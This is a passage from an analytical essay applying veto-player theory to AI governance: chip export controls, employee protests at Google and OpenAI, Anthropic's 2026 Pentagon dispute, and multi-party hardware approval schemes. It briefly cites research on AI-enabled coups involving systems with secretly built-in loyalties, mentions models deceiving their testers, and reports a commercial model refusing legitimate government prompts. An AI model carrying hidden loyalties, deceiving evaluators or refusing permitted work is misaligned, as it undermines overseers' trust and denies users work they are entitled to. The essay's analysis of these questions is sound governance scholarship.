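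The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about past arrangements can be contested.

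Once Nvidia has delivered a chip, the owner doesn't need the company's consent to use it, but may need the American government's consent to use it in a particular way. Because the government cannot switch the chip off, its threat is to withhold future ones. That threat matters more to data-centre operators who plan to expand than to those who have all the chips they need. The government's control over existing chips therefore still depends on the scarcity of new ones.

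### The substitutes that controls helped to create

On 2 December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was handling substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample, the system typically began answering in about 0.28 seconds, which is fast enough for a commercial service. DeepSeek therefore no longer needed Nvidia's agreement, at least to run this model. It also published the code under a licence that lets other developers use it, which should make it cheaper for them to move to Huawei.

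The same code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has gained an alternative to Nvidia but can still use its chips. Running a model is also easier than training one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips have only begun to power training runs. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

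American controls were only one of the causes. Hugging Face notes that China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, and Beijing's import restrictions gave companies another reason to use them. But the controls made a domestic supplier much more valuable, and Beijing was willing to leave 600,000 better chips in storage, which suggests how much it wanted one.

Other evidence suggests that the refusal is still working. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power supply from the cooling equipment on the roofs and its chips from Huawei's sales. They put its capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the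 largest in the world. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the upper figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Comparing two sites is an imperfect way to compare two countries, since China could spread its chips over more sites. Production figures avoid that problem and show an even larger gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that each will have about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's chips would then provide roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power in total. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

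Much of this gap comes from the first link in the chain, because SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the scanners it would need to match TSMC. Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce its own scanners until after 2030. Memory is another bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-speed memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei also has few chips left over for customers outside China. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off selling its chips abroad, although by December TechNode reported that Huawei's cloud arm would offer Ascend computing overseas.

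The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the controls should stay, arguing that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market harmed the United States. A supporter of exports could add that refusing to sell creates a competitor whose chips will later make the refusal useless. The two sides disagree mainly about timing. If the years before 2030 matter most for AI, a four-year delay is close to a block, but if they don't, the controls will have created a permanent rival while causing only a temporary shortage of chips in China.

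Compute is also only one ingredient of a good model. China's best models are some months behind the American ones, a much smaller gap than in chips. Export controls on chips have probably done more to limit how many models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve than to prevent them from building a strong model.

### Suppliers with a veto of their own

Microsoft's refusal to provide some services to Israel's Unit 8200 is the best evidence that a supplier can act independently. Israel is a close ally of the United States, and no government had publicly ordered Microsoft to act. But other companies could also provide storage, so the refusal did more to make the unit change suppliers than to stop its work. Refusals have lasted longest when governments backed them, as with advanced lithography scanners and chips for China, because a government can also restrict alternative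 suppliers.

American jurisdiction extends beyond American companies. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps the worldwide scope of the earlier Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers chips made abroad with American technology. The US government can use it to control what TSMC ships from Taiwan. An operator that needs TSMC, Nvidia and an American cloud company therefore mostly faces one veto player, the US government, rather than three on decisions the government cares about.

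The suppliers still do more than carry out state policy. Nvidia helped persuade Washington to relax its controls, and Amazon's research helped trigger the order against Anthropic's models in June. Because a licence permits a sale without requiring one, a supplier can also refuse a sale its government has approved, though it mostly cannot go ahead with one its government has blocked. This matters for the concentration of power because suppliers can add to a government's restraint on a developer but are poorly placed to restrain the government that licenses them.

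A supplier would have a strong veto of its own only if its customers had no substitute and no government controlled its sales. ASML is harder to replace than any other company in the chain, but it needs export licences from the Dutch government. After pressure from Washington, that government has withheld the licence for selling ASML's most advanced scanners to China since 2019.

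## Developers and employees who refuse

Outside suppliers seldom stop an AI developer unless a government backs them. A developer's own managers and staff may be harder to work around. In an early application of veto-player theory, Belfield treated the government, managers and employees as veto players over US research on autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. In 2020 most leading American AI organisations did no such research for the government. Officials and some managers wanted that to change, but a significant group of employees did not, so Belfield expected the status quo to last.

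Belfield took three factors from Tsebelis: the number of players, how similar their positions are (congruence) and how united each group is (cohesion). Managers and officials seemed to have thought they were the only two players, and were unprepared for employees to be a third. The three players' positions were far apart, because many officials and managers wanted military work to be widespread and uncontroversial, while many employees, perhaps most, objected to it. Belfield thought the ethics principles the Pentagon was then developing might narrow that gap. AI researchers were fairly united by shared conferences and professional norms, though they still argued about how far to help the military. He forecast that the situation would broadly continue, and saw the researchers' cohesion as the main uncertainty.

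The number of players probably matters less here than Belfield suggests. If the managers' position lies between those of the officials and the staff, the managers would block only changes that one of the other two would block anyway. The forecast then depends on whether the staff can block anything.

### Project Maven and the end of Google's weapons pledge

Belfield's best evidence came from Google. In March 2018 the public learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract.

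Google may have been able to do the work despite its employees' objections, so their protest may not have been a true veto. Management needs only enough willing people with the right skills. If a project takes fifty engineers, the objections of 3,000 others do not block it. The signatories were also a small minority of Google's staff. They had influence because skilled replacements were scarce and because Google depends on public goodwill. Belfield contrasted Google with Palantir, a data company that relies on a few large clients and has less to fear from consumers.

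Google's employees ended their company's part in Project Maven, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. Palantir now runs the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that programme.

Later campaigns had mixed results. Two Google employees who organised against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, wrote that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A one-day strike by 20,000 Google employees and contractors over sexual harassment helped end compulsory arbitration for full-time staff. Employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce wrote open letters against work for American immigration agencies, but their success was less clear.

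Belfield's forecast held for about five years. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Six years earlier, in an interview Belfield quotes, Hassabis had said that AI researchers "individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them.

Google became more willing to fire employees who protested. In April 2024 it fired about 50 workers, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. *Time* reported that year that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed a letter asking it to drop its military contracts, with no visible effect. Google's Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, when ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

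Belfield's narrow forecast may still be right, because an office assistant for military staff is not an autonomous weapon. But the forecast relied on a wider reluctance to work with the military, which has largely gone from company policy. Google's conduct would look much the same whether the researchers had changed their minds or management had stopped needing their agreement.

### How OpenAI's staff reversed a dismissal

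In November 2023 OpenAI's employees had far more power than Google's, and they used it to protect their chief executive, Sam Altman. The non-profit board that controlled the company could dismiss him without asking investors or staff, and it voted to do so on 16 November. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had expressed doubts about his leadership, and that directors had been surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund.

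The board was reluctant to explain the dismissal. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors thirty minutes to explain it or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a contemporary account, reports that the company's president, three senior researchers and dozens of other staff had resigned by the end of the Friday the board announced the dismissal.

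By Monday, Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, had hired Altman. OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023). Microsoft had promised jobs to every OpenAI employee, according to the letter as quoted in *OpenAI is in crisis* (SBS).

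Three directors still held out, but a fourth, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had signed the letter. Investors were also pressing for Altman to come back, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft had signalled it would not oppose his return. Altman was chief executive again by 24 November (Hetzner, *Fortune*, 2023).

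On paper, the board could remove the operator's chief executive without anyone else's consent. In the worked example with reviewers, this kind of rule restrained the operator most. In practice, the board also needed the staff to keep working. This gave the staff a veto over the board's decision, and they used it to block a check on the chief executive.

The employees' threat to leave was powerful in large part because Microsoft had offered them jobs. They would have lost little by leaving, and Altman could have run much the same team outside the board's control. If the directors had refused the employees' demands and everyone who threatened to leave had done so, the company would have had 23 people left.

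The employees may have been right about the board. The directors would not explain a decision of that size, which gave staff little reason to trust them, and the company later attributed it to a breakdown in communication, not to safety or financial misconduct. Staff also would not have protected a chief executive they disliked. But the board's power was supposed to work even when the company was doing well and its staff were happy. Employees may oppose a correction because they believe in their leader, or because it threatens their jobs or the value of their shares. In those cases, adding them as veto players makes the leader more secure.

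### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon differed from Project Maven because the refusal came from management. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

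The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, based mostly on uncontested facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions.

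On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would cut it off from the government and its contractors, and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

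Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the company could not agree "in good conscience". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for agencies that depended on them to do so. Hegseth announced the designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

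Anthropic could veto a change to its contract but not a military operation. The limits were only contractual. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A commander who ignored the limits would have broken the agreement, perhaps without Anthropic finding out. The nearest thing to an operational veto was a proposal described in a court declaration by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations. He said Anthropic had suggested in December that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits.

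The Pentagon's practical objection was reasonable. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) argued that the boundaries of the two prohibited uses were unclear and that the department could not negotiate every case with a supplier. Thayer later argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. There is also a democratic objection, since voters can remove a president but not the managers of an AI company.

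Part of Anthropic's case was that the law was out of date. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may already collect information about people, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law did not foresee what AI could do with it. This is drift in Hacker's sense. Amodei also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people.

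A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, limits on those two uses would have restricted it little at first, and the dispute was mainly about who should decide.

Hegseth's ultimatum changed the default outcome of a refusal, much as the expiring permit did in the formal model. A supplier that rejects a customer's terms normally loses only that customer, but Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It refused anyway, so its veto over its own terms was effective as well as formal.

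### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. The company challenged both designations in separate courts on 9 March, with split results so far.

| Government measure | Court | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under a defence procurement law | District court, San Francisco | Struck down in August |
| Order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's products | District court, San Francisco | Blocked in August |
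| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | District court, San Francisco | Blocked in August |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

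The appeals court gave more weight to military judgement. In April it refused to suspend the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial loss against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

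That concern is hard to square with the evidence in San Francisco that Anthropic cannot shut down an installed model. But a model may still refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude it was using rejected some legitimate prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Another company's model could do the same, so this is more a reason to test models before relying on them than to single out Anthropic.

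If only one law had been available, Lin's ruling would have ended the designation. The second law served as a substitute, as ordinary bills did for the French majority under President Mitterrand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

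### Whether the refusal stopped the use or changed the supplier

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater". The Pentagon quickly found another supplier, but removing Claude took more than seven months.

The military kept using Claude during that time. McNamee, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that it remained part of the American campaign in Iran through the Maven Smart System, which helped identify and rank targets. Replacement was slow, according to *Scientific American*, because technicians had to remove each integration separately and any new model needed security approval before it could enter a classified system. Anthropic refused the new terms but never withdrew the model. Hegseth had told the company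 to keep supplying the Pentagon during the transition, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover.

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). All the Maven work had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either, though he had good reason to play down the effect of losing Claude. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, later than planned, according to BBC reporting relayed in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

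The refusal changed who supplies military AI in general. Its effect on the two disputed uses is harder to judge, because the public does not know whether the Pentagon has used any company's model for them. Anthropic can say that its own product is no longer available for either use, but it can't show that the Pentagon has given up anything.

The refusal may have weakened any later refusals. Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on one model a mistake and said its main aim was now to have several. Being refused gave the Pentagon a reason to find substitutes, as it had given China a reason to support Huawei. OpenAI or xAI would now have less leverage if either objected to a military use.

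The penalties may also discourage other companies from refusing. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or formal process. Anthropic makes the same argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In Ganghof's terms, suppliers would keep the formal right to reject a contract but be less willing to use it.

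Anthropic's position was stronger where it had a product others could not match. In April, while the dispute was in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, although the government had publicly said it would stop using Anthropic's technology. News reports that month, which Lin's order cites, said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos. Such a lead strengthens Anthropic's position only until a competitor catches up.

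Employees at other companies supported Anthropic but did not stop their own employers from taking the work. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief arguing that the penalties would discourage the experts who best understand the technology from discussing its dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the Washington case, in their personal capacities. Supporting a rival's refusal this way takes some courage, but it does not deprive the employees' own companies of anything they need, and OpenAI's and Google's models are now on the Pentagon's portal.

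### When a developer restrains itself

A developer can also refuse to build or release its own model. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, the same month it defied the Pentagon, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision.

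The case for dropping a commitment to pause is that if other developers continue, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, perhaps from a company that takes less care, and the developer that paused loses money and influence. The objection is that every developer can reason this way, so none ever stops. A pause also has some value even if others continue, because it removes one source of risk and gives outsiders a reason to ask why they have not paused too.

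In veto-player theory, a company's promise adds no veto player if the company can repeal it without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic's later conduct suggests that its promise was not essential to restraint, since the company alone decided to postpone a training run in the autumn without being bound to do so.

If every leading developer paused together, none would be left to take the others' place. But competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

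The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement from public statements, because each leader could have reached the same view independently. Their suit still shows the legal risk of a joint pause. One company can lawfully pause alone, but others can easily undercut it, so a joint pause would be more effective. Antitrust suspicion is reasonable, since established companies could use a safety agreement to protect their lead. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to clarify which discussions are safe, though it would not prevent a private lawsuit.

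### Whether automation makes staff dispensable

Employees' power depends on the work that only they can do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that people who seize power have always needed cooperation from others who could refuse, such as soldiers and officials. If AI systems can do the work of those others, a leader may no longer need their consent. The main risks the paper identifies are AI systems loyal to a single leader, loyalties secretly built into systems that seem trustworthy, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful models.

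An AI company is one of the first places where this could happen, because its models are especially good at the kind of work its own staff do. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Claude used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

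Choosing experiments is close to the skilled judgement that made researchers scarce when Belfield wrote. He left open whether the supply of trained people would outgrow demand and weaken their bargaining power, and he noted that employers could not keep going with a skeleton crew. Automation could make researchers less scarce and let employers operate with fewer staff. The 23 OpenAI employees who had not signed the 2023 letter could not have run the company. A similar number with today's models might at least keep an existing service going for a while, which would give management more time to hire replacements.

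Automating staff work would not always favour the chief executive. OpenAI's board gave way because the company could not operate without its staff, so a board with access to models capable of doing their work might have held firm. Automation gives more power to whoever controls the models during a dispute. That will usually be management, because directors seldom run the computers themselves.

Evidence also suggests that people remain necessary. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. A laboratory would take a large risk by dismissing everyone who could spot such errors.

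A few key employees might even gain leverage. As AI takes over routine work, the rest of the work depends on the tasks humans still do, so the people who do them become more valuable. They might be the engineers who keep a large training run from failing, the security staff who control access to the weights, or the researchers who can tell whether a model is deceiving its testers. Ten such people could also agree on a joint refusal far more easily than 700 could.

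A chief executive can choose ten people for their loyalty, pay them extremely well and watch them closely, which is much harder with a large staff. With a small staff, fewer people would also know about a dangerous project, so fewer could warn anyone outside. Key employees lose their power to block a project once a model can do their part of the job, unless the company's rules give them a formal right to refuse.

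## Proposals to require several parties' consent

Several proposals would give governments, auditors, outside supervisors or researchers a formal right to refuse, which does not depend on its holder being hard to replace. The proposals are evidence of what people could build and what rules they could write, but not of how anyone would use these rights, because there is almost no experience of them in frontier AI. As recently as October, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) found no leading laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

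### Several keys for one training run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses dividing control of the "start switch" for large training runs among several parties. The method relies on cryptographic signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A developer would describe its planned run to the parties, perhaps a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. Each party would sign if it approved, and the chips would start the run only after every party had signed.

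If a chip needs every party's signature to work, each signatory would have a veto over its use and would be a veto player in Tsebelis's strict sense. A developer could not avoid the veto by changing cloud companies, because the lock is in the chip. Older chips, and new ones from makers outside the scheme, would still work without signatures.

Sastry and colleagues compare requiring several parties to approve a training run to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that several authorised people must open together. The locks reduce the danger from one person's error or malice and make it clearer who is responsible. But the comparison is a poor guide to deadlock. Approvers of training runs would serve different organisations and regularly have to judge whether a run was wise, while the people who hold the keys to a nuclear weapon serve one government and almost never have to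 turn them. Nearly everyone is also content for a nuclear weapon to stay locked, whereas a blocked training run might have produced something useful.

Sastry and colleagues think that requiring several signatures could either reduce or increase the concentration of power. It stops one reckless actor from imposing risks on everyone else, but it also gives each signatory enormous power over technical progress. They warn that well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto have blocked desirable changes, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were supposed to serve. They cite the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who coined the word "vetocracy" for a system in which so many parties can block decisions that nobody has enough power to make them. This paralysis can also frustrate voters into turning to an authoritarian leader, so too many vetoes may concentrate power.

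*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives multiparty control of training its lowest feasibility rating, "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what should happen if one of them does not respond. A signatory that never answers has the same effect as one that refuses. Signatories also need enough information about a training run to judge it, but developers treat many of the relevant details as trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a claim without revealing the information behind it.

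### Who may change the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, contains a more detailed institutional design. An extra processor attached to each AI chip would enforce a set of rules, for example by blocking the training of any model above a certain size that had not passed safety checks. A set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, would control changes to the rules. In the basic version, a change would take effect only if every approver signed it. Smaller states could share one signature.

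Requiring unanimity makes it hard for any one government to use the chips for its own political ends. However, stricter rules cannot pass until the approver least worried about the danger agrees, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who worries very little.

The main alternative is *k*-of-*n* approval, in which any *k* of the *n* approvers can pass a change. If states hold different numbers of the *n* votes, one can block a change alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* of them. When five states have one vote each and four votes are enough, no state can block a safety rule alone, but four states can also pass a change that harms the fifth. They could slow down the type of chip it mostly uses, or press it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, although a state might accept a *k*-of-*n* rule if it did not know whether it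 would be restraining others or being restrained itself.

Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep using an outdated version. In the strictest design, the chips would then lock until every approver had signed a new set. One approver could keep everyone else's chips locked by refusing to sign, and a state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could refuse without losing the use of them. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the current rules.

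Allowing extensions changes who gains from disagreement. If the chips lock when the rules expire, deadlock favours the approver most willing to see AI development stop. If a majority can extend the old rules, deadlock favours whoever likes those rules, which will often be too weak because the field moves fast. The rule for extensions can therefore turn a power to block use of the chips into something close to a power to block corrections to the rules.

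Extensions can be abused too. With three approvers, any two could refuse to extend the rules until the third met their demands. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly sign stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose technical defences, such as numbering each signature so that nobody can approve two conflicting versions, but leave the details to further research.

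Another possibility is a fallback ruleset, a restrictive set of rules that the chips would adopt when approval lapsed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an earlier part of the same project, describes a fallback that might still let clusters of chips run any workload if they were too small to do anything highly dangerous, and let larger clusters run particular models that authorities had permanently approved. But permanent approval is risky, because people may discover what a model can do only long after its release. Aarne and Petrie liken the fallback to a bill of rights, since no later rule could take away the computing it protects. They also expect the fallback to be very hard to build into early versions.

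Some proposals would let any one approver halt the AI industry, on the grounds that a technology that could threaten humanity's survival should need every major stakeholder's consent. The case for this would be stronger if the veto covered only chips for research and development, so that existing services kept running. Otherwise, a government in a trade dispute could threaten to cut off AI services that another country's hospitals use.

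Even the narrower veto has drawbacks. The stakeholders in this design are mostly governments, which may consent to things their citizens would refuse. A state that is behind in AI could withhold its signature to catch up, or charge for it like the permit sellers in the anticommons model. A state that had escaped the controls could also use a veto over research to block the changes needed to restrain it, if it were still an approver.

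*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with a small number of vetoes. Its governing council would begin with the United States and China, and the treaty would limit how many parties must agree to later changes so that the rules can adapt. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. In Tsebelis's model, excluding a country makes agreement easier if its position is more extreme than those of the two powers, but not if it lies between them. Countries with more extreme positions would also have the most reason to stay outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

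### A binding veto for researchers

Researchers could also hold a formal veto over how others use their work. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that ethics statements and impact assessments record risks without giving anyone the power to act on them. They propose committees that could forbid particular transfers and deployments, such as use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control or in mass surveillance of minorities. Universities could write these powers into their licences, and funders could make them a condition of grants, so no new treaty would be needed.

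The sample charter describes a committee of eight: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto requires five votes. The committee has 30 days to deliberate, researchers can appeal to a separate board, and the committee reviews every veto once a year.

Under the scheme Sahoo and colleagues propose, a use goes ahead unless five people agree to stop it, whereas a signature scheme requires consent first. Neither the three researchers nor the two community representatives can stop a use by themselves, so the veto belongs to the committee. Yet Sahoo and colleagues argue that affected communities should hold veto authority directly. They are also inconsistent about the veto's scope, since they would leave publication free but their sample grant condition sends some work to the committee before publication. This matters because other people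 can copy and modify code once it is public, so publication may be the last point at which anyone can refuse.

Sahoo and colleagues support their proposal with three comparisons, whose limits they largely acknowledge.

| Comparison | Who can refuse, and what | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Inspectors can refuse to certify that a state is complying | They cannot stop a weapons programme, and a state can leave the treaty |
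| Research ethics boards | A board can stop a study on people from starting | It has no control over how others use the findings |
| Export controls | A government can refuse to license a transfer | Researchers have no veto |

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, up from five when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Some forecasts had expected 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. The treaty probably helped limit their spread, but it does not rely on an inspectors' veto. Inspectors can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, so the most powerful states can block sanctions against themselves or their allies.

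Research ethics boards are the closest match. The United States required them after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The boards show that an institution can give a committee binding power over a study before it begins. But their authority covers risks to the people in the study, while military use of research usually comes later and harms others.

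Export controls, such as those on chips, show that a binding licence can slow the spread of technology. However, the government that issues the licence may want the same technology for its own forces, so export controls support the case for a state's veto over foreign buyers much better than the case for a researcher's veto over the state.

The paper also includes a small mathematical model, but the model assumes its conclusion. With six organisations in a chain, the formula makes responsibility about 13% enforceable. Adding a veto raises the figure to 100% by definition.

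One objection is that a government could capture such a committee and use it to suppress research into its own wrongdoing. Sahoo and colleagues respond by proposing narrow grounds for a veto, public decisions and appeals. They add that the alternative is to let militarisation continue almost unchecked. That last argument will not satisfy someone who thinks some military research is legitimate, or who fears a captured committee more than having none.

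### How many of five should agree

A stricter voting rule stops more abusive requests but also more sound ones, whoever the approvers are. Suppose each of five independent approvers has a 0.8 chance of approving a sound request and a 0.3 chance of approving an abusive one. Under unanimity, a sound request has a 0.8⁵, or 0.33, chance of passing. If four approvals are enough, it also passes in the five cases where exactly one approver refuses, which adds 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.41, for a total of 0.74.

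The table compares this arrangement with three in which the approvers are less independent. Each cell gives the chance that a sound request passes, then the chance that an abusive one does.

| Approvers | All five must agree | Four of five | Three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.33 / 0.002 | 0.74 / 0.03 | 0.94 / 0.16 |
| Three have an owner who decides for them | 0.51 / 0.03 | 0.77 / 0.15 | 0.80 / 0.30 |
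| All five follow one government | 0.80 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.30 |
| False evidence supports one abusive request in ten | 0.33 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.10 | 0.94 / 0.24 |

With independent approvers, unanimity stops nearly all abuse but also rejects two-thirds of sound requests. The best rule depends on *w*, the importance of avoiding wrongful approvals relative to wrongful refusals, which reflects both how common abusive requests are and how much harm they do. Three of five is the best of these rules when *w* is below about 1.5, four of five when it is between 1.5 and 14, and unanimity when it is higher. Unanimity is therefore much better suited to decisions that might cause an irreversible disaster than to routine ones.

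If one owner controls three of the approvers, a three-of-five rule lets that owner decide everything. In that case, unanimity becomes the best rule once *w* passes about 2, because only unanimity lets either of the other two approvers block a request alone. If all five approvers follow one government, the voting rule makes no difference.

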